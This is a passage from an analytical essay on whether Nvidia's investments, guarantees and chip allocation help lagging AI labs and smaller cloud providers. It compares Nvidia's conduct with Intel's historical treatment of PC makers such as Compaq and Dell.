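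OpenAI has also designed its own chip with Broadcom. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had released a chip for inference (answering users' queries) but still relied on Nvidia for training. Inference is easier to start with because a lab can move the busiest parts of a finished model to a new chip without risking its next training run. Jay Goldberg, a financial analyst, told Axios that Nvidia "does not have a lock" on inference, which dozens of competing chips now serve. He also said that Nvidia owns the training market, which seems to conflict with Google's and Anthropic's use of TPUs unless he meant only chips that anyone can buy.

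Labs with contracts for gigawatts of computing capacity still can't switch chips freely, partly because of how their models are designed. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the founder of a chip research firm, describes OpenAI's models as sparser than Anthropic's, meaning they use a smaller part of the model for each piece of text. This pulls the two labs towards different hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, designed parts of its model around an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs.

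Dylan Patel argues that Nvidia's advantage never really came from its CUDA software. If he is right, being able to write its own code, which Dwarkesh Patel stressed to Huang, won't be enough to make a lab independent of Nvidia. The lab may also have to design its next model for a different chip. That takes time, but a lab that releases new models every few months gets regular chances to do it.

The supply of other chips also limits a lab's bargaining power, because threatening to leave Nvidia only helps if other suppliers have enough chips to replace Nvidia's. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that the shortage of computing power would continue "no matter what". If a lab needs every chip it can find, a contract with AMD or Amazon adds to its Nvidia order instead of replacing it.

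### Huang's answer to the threat

Huang dismissed the idea that labs were turning away from Nvidia. "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend," he told Patel, adding that TPUs and Trainium would not have grown at all without it. Anthropic had needed billions of dollars from a supplier early on, when Nvidia could not invest that much. Google and Amazon provided the money, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Huang called his failure to see this need a mistake he would not repeat.

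His explanation is plausible, but it makes Anthropic look less like an exception. Other labs also need enormous sums, and Google, Amazon and AMD can all offer money or shares along with chips. OpenAI had agreed to use Trainium two months before the interview, and by August it had released its own chip. Google's use of TPUs for its own models never depended on Anthropic.

Nvidia's sales are better evidence for Huang's position than his account of its competitors is. Its revenue from hyperscalers rose from $43.1 billion to $60.1 billion between the April and October quarters, even though TPU shipments were growing quickly, according to Epoch AI. Huang also said that OpenAI's computing was still "vastly Nvidia", which remained true for training. More labs now use alternative chips, but this has not reduced Nvidia's sales so far.

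#### How much a custom chip saves

Huang also questioned how much money buyers save by using custom chips. Patel had suggested that a custom chip could be considerably worse than Nvidia's and still be worth using, because buyers avoid Nvidia's 70% margin. Huang replied that companies such as Broadcom, which help customers make custom chips, have margins of about 65%.

The amount a buyer saves by switching to a partner with a lower margin is sensitive to small differences in the margins. Nvidia's gross margin has been close to 75%. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make, and a partner with a 65% margin would sell it for $71, a saving of 29%. If Nvidia's margin were 70%, the same $100 chip would cost $30 to make and the partner would sell it for $86, which halves the saving to 14%.

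A buyer that wants its own custom chip must also pay to design it and write its software. If that cost $2 billion and the chip saved 14%, the buyer would have to replace about $14 billion of Nvidia chips to recover the cost. With a saving of 29%, it would have to replace about $7 billion. Only a few companies buy on that scale. A lab that rents a custom chip from a cloud company may not get the saving, because the cloud company sets the rent.

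These calculations assume both chips cost the same to make for a given amount of work. Huang insisted Nvidia offered the best performance for the total cost of owning and running a chip. He challenged Google and Amazon to prove otherwise on SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, which he said they were avoiding. Dylan Patel told Sequoia Capital that both companies were now working with SemiAnalysis to add their chips, so outsiders should be able to check at least the inference part of Huang's claim.

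### Whether alternatives have lowered Nvidia's price

Nvidia's gross margin would not have stayed so steady if competition had forced it to cut prices sharply. The drop that Nvidia forecasts for the next quarter, from 74.8% to 71.5% at the middle of the forecast range, is harder to interpret because lower prices or higher production costs could cause it. A drop of that size would require prices about 12% lower if costs stayed the same, or costs about 13% higher if prices did.

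Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that ends in January 2028. Because its costs have risen, Nvidia is probably planning to charge more, which suggests that its customers still have little power over the price of a chip.

It also tests Huang's claim to Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder or raises a quoted price because demand has gone up. Raising prices to cover costs wouldn't contradict that claim.

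If Nvidia does keep its prices fixed, strong customers may instead get better terms, such as more time to pay, and the gross margin would not show it. Nvidia normally expects payment soon after delivery, but it has given some buyers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year, depending on the size of their data-centre projects. At an interest rate of 5%, paying a year later is worth nearly 5% of the price. Those buyers are large, and many also have chips of their own, so it is impossible to tell whether their size or their chips got them the extra time.

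The average concession is much smaller. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated that the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days. At the same interest rate, 15 extra days are worth about 0.2% of the price. Tunguz thinks the longer terms help fund newer buyers as hyperscaler growth slows. If so, they are a sign of those buyers' weak finances rather than their bargaining power.

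Labs also get help from Nvidia's engineers. Huang said it was not unusual for them to make a lab's model run 50% faster, or even two or three times as fast. Doubling a chip's output is worth as much to the lab as getting a second chip free. This help could easily be Nvidia's most valuable concession, and it is one of the hardest for outsiders to see. If Nvidia gave some labs better engineers, or sent them sooner, it could shift the race in those labs' favor without changing its prices.

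#### Investment as a hidden discount

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because TPUs were a credible alternative, even though OpenAI had not yet deployed any. It argued that Nvidia preferred investing in labs to cutting its prices, because a price cut would lower its gross margin.

Counting Nvidia's investment in a lab as a discount on chips probably overstates the discount by a lot, because the discount is only the amount Nvidia overpays for the lab's shares. If a lab buys $100 of chips and Nvidia pays $30 for shares worth $30, the lab has raised money but paid full price for the chips. If the shares are worth only $20, the discount is $10, and it reaches the full 30% only if the shares are worthless. The investment may still be very valuable to a lab that can't raise the money elsewhere, but the benefit is then better access to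 finance rather than cheaper chips.

A more recent deal gives better evidence that alternatives to Nvidia matter. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data-centre site in Ohio, whose computers will need about 4.25 gigawatts. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia would not have needed to ask for exclusivity if OpenAI had no other source of AI systems.

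But the guarantee also reflects OpenAI's weakness, because it ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia says it offers such support because labs and AI clouds can't yet borrow on the terms they need, but it expects its large cloud customers to arrange their own sites. The exclusivity and the need for a guarantee together suggest that OpenAI had some bargaining power but no cheap way to use that power.

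There is little evidence that labs pay less per chip because they have alternatives to Nvidia, and somewhat better evidence that alternatives help them get financing. For premise 1, this means Nvidia has something to gain from a second strong customer, since the leading labs can extract concessions. The gain is probably modest while chips are scarce, but it would grow if Google, Amazon and AMD had enough spare chips to take over a whole order.

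### Suppliers that run labs of their own

Labs that avoid Nvidia often end up buying from a competing AI developer. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic while developing Gemini, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic while developing Grok. Both earn money by supplying a rival, but unlike Nvidia, they also lose money when that rival takes their users.

How much a lab loses by renting chips to a rival depends on where the rival's new users come from. Suppose extra chips would let Anthropic take $10 billion of profit from other labs, in proportion to their market share. A lab with 40% of the rest of the market would lose $4 billion, so it wouldn't rent out the chips unless it earned at least that much from doing so. A lab with 5% would lose only $500 million. A laggard with spare chips should therefore be the most willing to supply a strong rival.

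SpaceX fits this pattern. Jing puts its April 2026 agreement with Anthropic at $45 billion, which would be $15 billion a year for three years. Since xAI is one of the smaller frontier labs, most of the users Anthropic gains would probably not come from xAI.

Jing also worries that SpaceX might learn when Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it uses, and that it could harm Anthropic by raising prices or providing worse service. Jing's other concern is that the income from Anthropic could make SpaceX less eager to compete with it. This second outcome seems more likely while the contract is so valuable, since poor service would put that income at risk.

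The deal gives Anthropic access to chips held by SpaceX, whose AI lab is further behind. Anthropic gains another source of Nvidia chips without having to negotiate with Nvidia, although SpaceX may have to go back to Nvidia for replacements.

Google has more to lose from supplying Anthropic because Gemini is a leading model, but it has three reasons to supply it anyway. It earns rent, and it owns shares in Anthropic, so it gets back part of any profit that Anthropic takes from Gemini. Refusing would also do little to protect Gemini if Anthropic could get similar chips from Amazon or Nvidia. For the same reason, the merged supplier in Hart and Tirole's model keeps selling to a rival that has another source.

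During a shortage, however, a TPU that Anthropic rents is one that DeepMind can't use. Google can therefore be a dependable supplier when it has spare chips, but much less so when both labs need them for their next models. It also gains most from helping a lab that draws users from OpenAI rather than from Gemini. This incentive could narrow or widen the gap between labs, depending on which lab is ahead.

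Nvidia also competes with the labs to some extent. It develops its own open models, Nemotron, and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to secwatch.observer. But Nvidia describes open models as a way to increase demand for its products. If cheap open models take business from the labs, Google and SpaceX lose revenue from their own models, while Nvidia can still sell the chips that run the cheaper ones.

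## How Nvidia has supported smaller clouds and many labs at once

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same months of 2025. By then it had also committed $32 billion to neoclouds and guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' payments.

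Nvidia clearly has the money to help customers that are behind. Premise 2 also requires that the help make a difference, and premise 3 requires that it go to the customers that are behind.

Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Supplies account for $390 billion of that, and neocloud commitments and guarantees account for the other $150 billion. Nvidia will pay out on the guarantees only if a customer can't pay.

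### The queue for scarce chips

During a shortage, an early delivery may help a lab more than money would. A lab that quadruples its computing power each year, as OpenAI roughly has, adds about 41% every three months. If all its chips arrive three months late, it has about 29% less computing power than it would have had.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia fills orders first in, first out. It asks customers for forecasts, but only a purchase order gets them a place in the queue. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first to avoid slowing its own output. Huang also said that he did have dinner with Oracle's Larry Ellison and xAI's Elon Musk, but he denied a story that they had begged him for GPUs there, saying they just had to place an order.

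The rule is not entirely neutral, because Nvidia influences who can order early. Huang said in the same interview that American labs are the first to hear about new chips and get the first chance to buy them. "And if they don't have enough money, we even invest in them," he added. A lab that hears about new chips late, can't pay for them or has nowhere to put them will order late, even if Nvidia then treats every order alike. So when Nvidia helps a lab pay for chips or build a data centre, it also helps that lab order earlier.

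Early delivery is worth more when Nvidia keeps its prices fixed. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Sequoia Capital that neoclouds used to rent out GPUs for about $12–13 billion a year per gigawatt, and that SpaceX was charging Google about $25 billion. If Nvidia doesn't raise its price when rents double, whoever gets the chips keeps the difference of about $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Nvidia could therefore give a laggard a large subsidy by delivering early at the standard price. However, SpaceX could charge more partly because its chips were already running, while neoclouds usually sell capacity they haven't finished building.

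Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows its rule, because it doesn't publish order and delivery dates. The share of its data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers rose from 31% to 44% in the year to October 2026. This could be because Nvidia favoured smaller customers or because their orders grew faster.

The first deliveries of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, are slightly more informative. CoreWeave and Nebius, two fairly small companies, got it at about the same time as Google, Microsoft and Oracle. secwatch.observer doesn't list Amazon, which has its own chips, among the recipients. Google has its own chips too, so Amazon's absence doesn't show that Nvidia makes such customers wait.

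### Investments and promises to neoclouds

*Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and $2 billion in Nebius in March. Dwarkesh Patel cited reports that Nvidia was backstopping CoreWeave for up to $6.3 billion, which means it had promised to pay for capacity CoreWeave couldn't rent to anyone else.

A backstop is useful because a neocloud has to pay for chips before it earns rent from them. According to Dylan Patel, CoreWeave signs up a tenant about six months before the data centre is running, then borrows against the contract to pay for the chips. A promise from Nvidia can reassure a lender much as a tenant's contract does.

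Suppose a neocloud needs $2.5 billion a year to repay a loan. Its data centre would earn $3 billion a year if full, but the lender worries that half of it will stay empty and it will earn only $1.5 billion. If Nvidia promises to rent any empty half at two thirds of the normal price, the data centre would still earn $2.5 billion in that case, so the lender can agree to the loan. Nvidia pays nothing if other customers fill the data centre.

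Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that without Nvidia's help, CoreWeave would not exist and Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. He described his approach as doing "as much as needed, as little as possible". He saw no reason for Nvidia to become a cloud company, because the world already has plenty of them, and he preferred to leave lending to the finance industry.

Nvidia's support may be only part of the reason neoclouds succeeded. Dylan Patel said they also benefited because hyperscalers had designed their networks and security for ordinary cloud computing, and some of that equipment slowed AI work down. Tests by his firm, SemiAnalysis, found that CoreWeave's GPUs performed better than those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though CoreWeave gives SemiAnalysis free computing power for its tests. Neocloud staff also own shares in their companies, so they can get rich by finishing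 a data centre early.

Nvidia's support for smaller clouds makes the cloud market more even, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for the labs. A lab that is behind benefits only if it can afford to rent computing power from these clouds. The support can also help labs that are already ahead. CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's main providers, according to Epoch AI, so helping CoreWeave also helps one of the leading labs.

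### Stakes in leaders and laggards

On 26 July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion in other companies' shares, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and $2.2 billion the year before that. It had promised to invest another $25 billion. Net gains on these holdings over the next three months were only $1.8 billion, according to Osmonbekov. If Nvidia sold nothing, its holdings would have been worth between about $101 billion and $126 billion by late October, depending on how much of the promised money it had invested. New deals could have pushed the total higher.

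Much of the $99 billion has little to do with the race between labs. At the end of June, Nvidia's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it had bought for $5 billion, was worth $30 billion. Since March, Nvidia has also committed at least $6.5 billion to companies that make optical parts for data centres.

The finance chief, Colette Kress, gave a more useful figure when she told analysts that Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs. Public reports account for most of it:

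| Lab | Nvidia's support | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 billion in shares, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Among the leaders |
| Anthropic | A reported $10 billion in shares | Among the leaders |
| Google DeepMind | No investment reported | Among the leaders |
| xAI | Shares in its owner, SpaceX, worth $21 billion in June, and help with running its own data centre | Behind |
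| Meta | No investment reported | Behind |
| Newer labs, such as Thinking Machines | Smaller investments | Far behind |

OpenAI and Anthropic together got about $40 billion, or 80% of the money Kress described, so this doesn't look like a programme for helping labs that are behind. But a smaller sum can matter more to a smaller lab, and a new lab with few other investors might not survive without Nvidia's money.

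The SpaceX stake is hard to interpret because its value also depends on rockets and satellites. It still gives Nvidia a financial interest in xAI as well as in the two labs it has funded most heavily. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia tries to invest in all the "great, amazing foundation model companies", which develop large general-purpose models. That is roughly true of the independent labs, while Google and Meta can fund their own labs from their profits.

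### OpenAI, from a letter of intent to a guarantee

Nvidia's support for OpenAI has changed form twice:

| Date | What Nvidia announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A letter of intent to invest in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Up to $100 billion |
| February 2026 | A purchase of shares in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | A guarantee of OpenAI's lease and power payments in Ohio | Up to $105 billion |

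The letter of intent tied Nvidia's money directly to the use of its chips. In February, Nvidia bought shares for less than a third of the planned sum. Huang said Nvidia invested because OpenAI needed the money before going public and because he expected it to become an incredible company.

Nvidia (2026) described the Ohio deal on 17 August. SB Energy, a data-centre developer in which SoftBank and OpenAI had already invested, will own and run the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI is the customer for all 8 gigawatts. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts, has an option on the other 3.75, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

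At the same rate, a guarantee covering the whole site would be about $198 billion. Axios also cited a report that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre. According to Axios, Nvidia was considering a total of more than $750 billion in AI investments, financing deals and partnerships, although only part of that would put its own money at risk.

A guarantee can be much cheaper for Nvidia than buying shares. Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI stops paying at the start, and that Nvidia could then find another tenant at 60% of the rent. The expected cost would be $4.2 billion, about five days of Nvidia's current operating income. But OpenAI would be most likely to fail if demand for AI collapsed, and then there might be no other tenant. In that case the expected cost would be $10.5 billion, and Nvidia would be losing chip sales at the same time.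 James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" in this way.

Nvidia's near-exclusivity at the site could be worth a lot over a 20-year lease. Huang said OpenAI could upgrade the data centres repeatedly as new generations of chips came out, so Nvidia could sell several complete sets of hardware for the same buildings.

The Ohio deal will have little direct effect on the race before 2028, when the first part of the site is due to open. Investors may be more willing to fund OpenAI once they know it will have the capacity, but until the site opens, OpenAI is competing using the chips it already has.

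### Open-weight models

Nvidia also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It releases its own Nemotron models and plans to buy Hugging Face. These models may be the cheapest way to help labs that are far behind, since a new lab can adapt one instead of paying to train its own from scratch.

Open models also help Nvidia sell chips because, as Dylan Patel explained, developers have designed many of the leading ones for its GPUs. A company that wants to run or adapt one of these models will often choose Nvidia for that reason, even if it never writes any CUDA code.

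Huang worried about losing this advantage. He told Dwarkesh Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. According to Dylan Patel, DeepSeek has already designed its V4 model for both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's.

Nvidia can help a single lagging lab by investing in it or delivering its chips early, but leading labs can also study an open-weight model. A good free model also lowers the prices every lab can charge. So it can narrow the gap between labs while making the race less profitable for all of them. Labs with less to gain from winning might then buy fewer chips, but Nvidia would also sell chips to everyone who runs the free models.

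### What Huang and Dylan Patel say about the motive

Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia was splitting up the market by giving scarce chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. Huang said the premise was "just wrong" and described the queue for chips. He also said that Nvidia doesn't "pick winners" among the labs.

He gave two reasons for this: it isn't Nvidia's job, and Nvidia itself started out as one of 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design so flawed that anyone choosing between them would have expected it to fail. Nvidia was the only one that survived. He also acknowledged a commercial motive, saying that supporting everyone was imperative to Nvidia's business.

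Dwarkesh Patel asked how Nvidia could say it wasn't propping up neoclouds when some wouldn't exist without it. Huang replied that the companies had to come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia would then help if they needed investment to get started. This explains how Nvidia chooses which neoclouds to help, but not what it gains by helping them.

Dylan Patel thinks Nvidia supports smaller clouds and many labs because Huang wants a "multipolar world". In his view, Huang would be in serious trouble if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had successful models, or if only hyperscalers built data centres. Nvidia therefore steers scarce chips to neoclouds and backstops their data centres. It also funds new labs and encourages others to fund them, though Patel isn't sure all of them make sense as investments. Patel thinks Huang likes Chinese labs for the same reason.

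He also said that Google, Amazon, CoreWeave and Crusoe all pay the same price for a GPU today. Nvidia would benefit later, because Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium would be weaker in five years if CoreWeave and Crusoe survive. A hyperscaler can encourage its tenants to use its own chips, while a neocloud that rents out only Nvidia's has no competing chip to promote. If he is right about prices, Nvidia isn't giving laggards the discount that some pricing models predict, and any favouritism must come through deliveries, financing or engineering help.

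Huang had good reasons to deny using shortages to shape the market, because Nvidia's customers fear favouritism and its large market share attracts competition authorities. Dylan Patel also has an interest, because he sells research to institutional clients and a striking account of Huang's strategy is good for business. Companies have also given his firm more than $50 million of hardware for its tests. The donors include CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius, but also Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it's hard to say which way the gifts would bias him. Patel offered no documents to support his account of Huang's motives.

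The two accounts overlap more than Huang's denial suggests. In both, Nvidia charges everyone the same price, has helped neoclouds grow and invests widely in labs. They differ on whether neoclouds get chips ahead of their place in the queue, and on whether the policy is meant to weaken the largest buyers or does so only as a side effect. Dylan Patel's account of the purpose seems plausible to me only for the clouds.

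 The money that went to labs needs a closer look.

Huang's view matters less since his resignation, which Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) reports that the board cited personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct and doesn't intend to reinstate him. Kress, now interim chief executive, said Nvidia's commitment to its customers and partners would not change. Kisner expects her to continue the investments with "a little more conservatism".

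### Three explanations compared

Nvidia could be supporting customers to create demand for its chips, to keep them from switching to rival chips, or to keep the field even. These motives would lead it to help different companies on different terms:

| Explanation | Who should get help | What Nvidia should ask for | When help should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating demand | Any buyer that would order more chips if it had the money | Orders | When the buyer can raise the money elsewhere |
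| Keeping customers from rival chips | Buyers that could realistically switch | Exclusivity, or a large share of their orders | When switching is no longer a threat |
| Keeping the field even | Whoever is behind | Nothing that would slow them down | When they have caught up |

#### Creating demand

PitchBook, a financial data company, takes the first view. In research that Axios saw, it argued that Nvidia doesn't care which lab wins as long as the labs buy its GPUs. That would explain why Nvidia funds both leading and trailing labs, why it expects hyperscalers to fund themselves, and why the Ohio guarantee ends once OpenAI has a good enough credit rating.

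If Nvidia invests $100 in a lab and the lab spends it all on Nvidia chips it wouldn't otherwise have bought, Nvidia earns about $75 in gross profit and still owns the shares. It makes money overall as long as the shares are worth more than $25.

But Nvidia is short of chips, and if another customer would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment hasn't created a sale. This explanation therefore works better for future years, when supply may have caught up. If all $390 billion of Nvidia's supply commitments went into products sold at a 72% margin, it would need to sell about $1.4 trillion of them, nearly four times its revenue over the past four quarters. Commitments on that scale give Nvidia a strong reason to make sure its customers will be able to pay.

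Nvidia is funding only part of its own sales, however. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares equals about a fifth of its revenue over the same nine months, and some of that money went to companies that don't buy its chips. Its guarantees and backstops support further orders, but many of those orders are still in the future.

#### Keeping customers from rival chips

The Ohio case is the best evidence for this explanation, because Nvidia asked for near-exclusivity when OpenAI had access to Trainium and a chip of its own. Huang's regret at not funding Anthropic early also supports it. Funding many new labs would help Nvidia avoid repeating that mistake, since nobody knows which will become the next Anthropic.

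Nvidia's stakes in labs haven't stopped the labs from using other chips. OpenAI agreed to use Trainium in February 2026, the same month that Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI. Anthropic announced a larger deal for TPUs in April, when Nvidia was already an investor. If Nvidia invested to secure the labs' loyalty, it hasn't worked very well, which may be why Nvidia asked for exclusivity in Ohio.

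The sizes of the stakes fit this explanation slightly better. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, Nvidia invested about $18,000 in OpenAI for each H100-equivalent the lab used, compared with $10,000 or less in Anthropic. OpenAI relied on Nvidia, while Anthropic already used two other kinds of chip. But two labs are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may simply have needed more money.

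#### Keeping the field even

This explanation fits the cloud market well. Nvidia has given neoclouds investments and backstops that it doesn't offer hyperscalers, and the neoclouds compete with companies that make rival chips. A desire to create demand would also explain much of this support, since neoclouds are the buyers that find it hardest to borrow. If Nvidia kept backstopping CoreWeave even if CoreWeave could borrow cheaply, that would favor the first explanation.

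The idea that Nvidia mainly wants to help laggards fits the labs much less well. About 80% of its known lab funding went to the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI also got the largest guarantee. Under that idea, we would expect xAI and the newer labs to have received a larger share.

Nvidia's support for OpenAI and Anthropic would fit the even-field explanation if Google is the real leader, because it would keep Google from pulling away. Google had around three times as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it doesn't depend on Nvidia. But Nvidia also sells Google its newest systems, and it would have the same reasons to fund Google's competitors if it cared only about selling chips.

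Creating demand is therefore the motive that explains the most, although it doesn't explain why Nvidia wanted exclusivity in Ohio. Premise 3 holds fairly well for clouds but poorly for labs, because the best publicly known terms went to a leading lab. The case for the premise would be much stronger if private order records showed that xAI or a new lab regularly got chips ahead of its turn.

### Whether any funded laggard has caught up

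Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab catching up with a supplier's help, but that help came from Google and Amazon. In Huang's view, no venture capitalist would have provided it at the time. Anthropic was already one of the leading labs when Nvidia invested. Its history suggests that a supplier can help a lab that is behind reach the frontier, at least if the lab is very good and the money comes early.

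xAI has had plenty of Nvidia chips and help with running them, but it remains behind. Some of its computing power now goes to its competitors. Besides its deal with Anthropic, SpaceX rents GPUs to Google for about $11 an hour each, according to Dylan Patel. Chips that Nvidia sold to a laggard are therefore helping two of the leaders. xAI could use the rent to pay for a comeback, but for now the arrangement probably widens the gap.

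Dylan Patel singled out Thinking Machines among the newer labs. He put its annual revenue at a few hundred million dollars, most of it apparently from Tinker, a product less than six months old. That is a fast start, but Tinker is a tool for customising existing models, so its sales don't show that Thinking Machines can build a frontier model of its own. Patel said it remained to be seen whether any of the new labs would break through.

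Nvidia has been investing on this scale for only about a year, which is a short time to build data centres and train several generations of models. Neoclouds have had quicker results, since they can rent out a chip as soon as it is running. However, their largest customers are likely to be the labs that can pay the most.

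## Earlier suppliers that sold to rival customers

Nvidia hasn't supported weaker customers for long enough to judge the results, but there are fuller records of older suppliers. Intel sold processors to competing computer makers, Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone companies, and critics have long accused Europe's naval arms firms of promoting the arms race before the First World War.

### Intel and the personal computer makers

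Intel makes the central processor in most personal computers. *Intel's Grip on PC Suppliers Weakens* (1994), a trade-press report, put Intel's share at nine out of ten PCs. From late 2002 to 2007, the company still had at least 70% of the world market for x86 processors, the type that runs Windows, according to the European Commission (2009).

Intel's customers couldn't easily make their own processors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1999) estimated that developing a new high-performance processor would probably cost more than $250 million, and that matching Intel's best would take at least four years. That was a serious obstacle for companies with thin profit margins. Google and Amazon, by contrast, can easily afford to develop accelerators.

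#### Help for the small makers

In the early 1990s hundreds of companies assembled PCs from standard parts. Slater wrote in *Intel's Predicament*, a 1994 trade newsletter editorial, that for most of them "a screwdriver is the most sophisticated engineering tool they possess". Compaq and IBM had real engineering departments and hoped to charge more for better machines.

Intel made it much harder for Compaq to get ahead of smaller PC makers by offering new technology first. It developed PCI, a faster connection between the processor and the rest of the computer, then built motherboards (a PC's main circuit board) that included PCI and its new Pentium processor. It sold these boards to many PC makers at attractive prices. A small mail-order company could therefore offer the newest technology almost as soon as Compaq could, and the price of Pentium computers quickly fell to what Slater called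 remarkably low levels.

Intel's advertising had a similar effect. Its "Intel Inside" campaign gave rebates to computer makers that promoted Intel's brand along with their own. Buyers learned to look for the processor and cared less about which company made the computer. Compaq dropped out in 1994, and its chief executive, Eckhard Pfeiffer, complained that the campaign made customers think all Intel PCs were alike.

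Pfeiffer also complained about prices. PC makers said Intel gave even its major buyers no more than 5% off. Processors made up around 30% of a PC's component cost, so the largest discount reduced that cost by only 1.5%. Small makers liked this policy because it took away one of the advantages of size.

This resembles premise 3, in which a dominant supplier helps weaker customers keep up. But the evidence suggests Intel wanted more sales, not a more even contest. In Slater's account, Intel thought PCs were improving too slowly and might lose customers to Apple's Macintosh and to workstations. Intel also received much of the industry's profit, so it was the only company that could afford the research.

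Intel faced a related problem. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel believed it lacked the ability to enter every market for products that work with its processors. It needed other companies to enter those markets, but those companies feared that Intel would later squeeze their profits. Intel used its internal organisation to make its promises to them more believable. Gawer and Cusumano (2013), in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, add that Intel chose carefully which of these markets to enter and gave away the related intellectual property.

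Intel lost some goodwill among its largest customers by helping smaller firms compete with them. Compaq signed a deal with AMD, Intel's main competitor, and bought a 5% stake in NexGen, a start-up designing another alternative to Intel's chips. IBM agreed to manufacture processors for a third competitor, Cyrix. Slater thought resentment of Intel was probably as important in Compaq's move to AMD as anything AMD offered. Similarly, in the bargaining example, a leader had less to lose by leaving the supplier after its share of the surplus shrank.

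Compaq's move away from Intel didn't last. Halfhill reported in *System Vendors Like Variety* (1994) that Intel would remain Compaq's primary supplier even after the AMD deal. AMD's next processor came out more than a year late. In January 1996 Compaq rejoined "Intel Inside" as part of a broader agreement in which the two companies licensed each other's patents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Compaq, Intel Patch Things Up* (1996).

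In a case that Intel settled in 1999, the FTC accused it of withholding advance technical information from Compaq and two other computer makers that were in patent disputes with Intel or its customers. A PC maker without that information would release its next model late. Nvidia could apply similar pressure because it decides which labs hear about new chips first, though no public evidence suggests that it has punished a lab this way.

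#### Payments to the large ones

Ten years later Intel was paying its biggest customers large sums. AMD had brought out the Athlon processor for PCs in 1999 and the Opteron for servers in 2003. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2010), almost everyone recognised both as better than Intel's processors. The SEC, which regulates what American companies tell investors, sued Dell, then among the world's largest PC makers, for hiding how much of its profit came from Intel.

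Dell bought processors only from Intel. In return it received rebates on top of its normal discounts and marketing payments:

| Three months from February | Intel's extra rebates to Dell | Share of Dell's operating income |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $61 million | 10% |
| 2003 | $99 million | 12% |
| 2004 | $207 million | 21% |
| 2005 | $388 million | 33% |
| 2006 | $723 million | 76% |

The rebates came to $4.3 billion over 17 quarters. They equaled about 4% of Dell's purchases from Intel in the first quarter and about 28% in the last.

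The SEC's account of Dell's negotiations with Intel shows that Dell used AMD as leverage. In 2003, Dell considered moving a quarter of its processor purchases to AMD and taking a stake in the company. Intel offered a new fund, which came to $258 million over four quarters. Two days after shaking hands on the deal, Dell's founder, Michael Dell, told colleagues to end the other talks. In early 2006, when Dell was about to announce computers with AMD processors, Intel agreed to pay another $120 million that quarter and $100 million in each of the next two, and Dell cancelled the announcement.

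Dell made the announcement anyway on 18 May, after disappointing results. Intel cut its rebates to Dell by $263 million from one quarter to the next, even though Dell hadn't yet bought a meaningful number of AMD processors. The cut equaled three quarters of the fall in Dell's operating income.

These rebates made it very expensive for Dell to buy even a few processors from AMD. Dell's executives expected to lose about half of the rebates if they did. If Dell had moved a quarter of its purchases to AMD in early 2006, or about $650 million of processors, losing half of its $723 million in rebates would have cost it about $360 million. AMD would have had to charge 56% less than Intel just to make up for that loss. Even with the smaller cut that Intel actually made, AMD would have had to charge 40% less.

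Intel could also make a threat that only works for a supplier whose customers compete with each other. A senior Dell executive warned in 2004 that Intel might give Dell's lost rebates to its competitors. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) quotes a prediction from an internal email that Intel would "use the added MCP [the rebate] to compete against us". This would have hurt Dell more the stronger its nearest competitor was. It is evidence for a possibility suggested by Inderst and Wey's model, that strong rivals make it riskier for a customer to leave.

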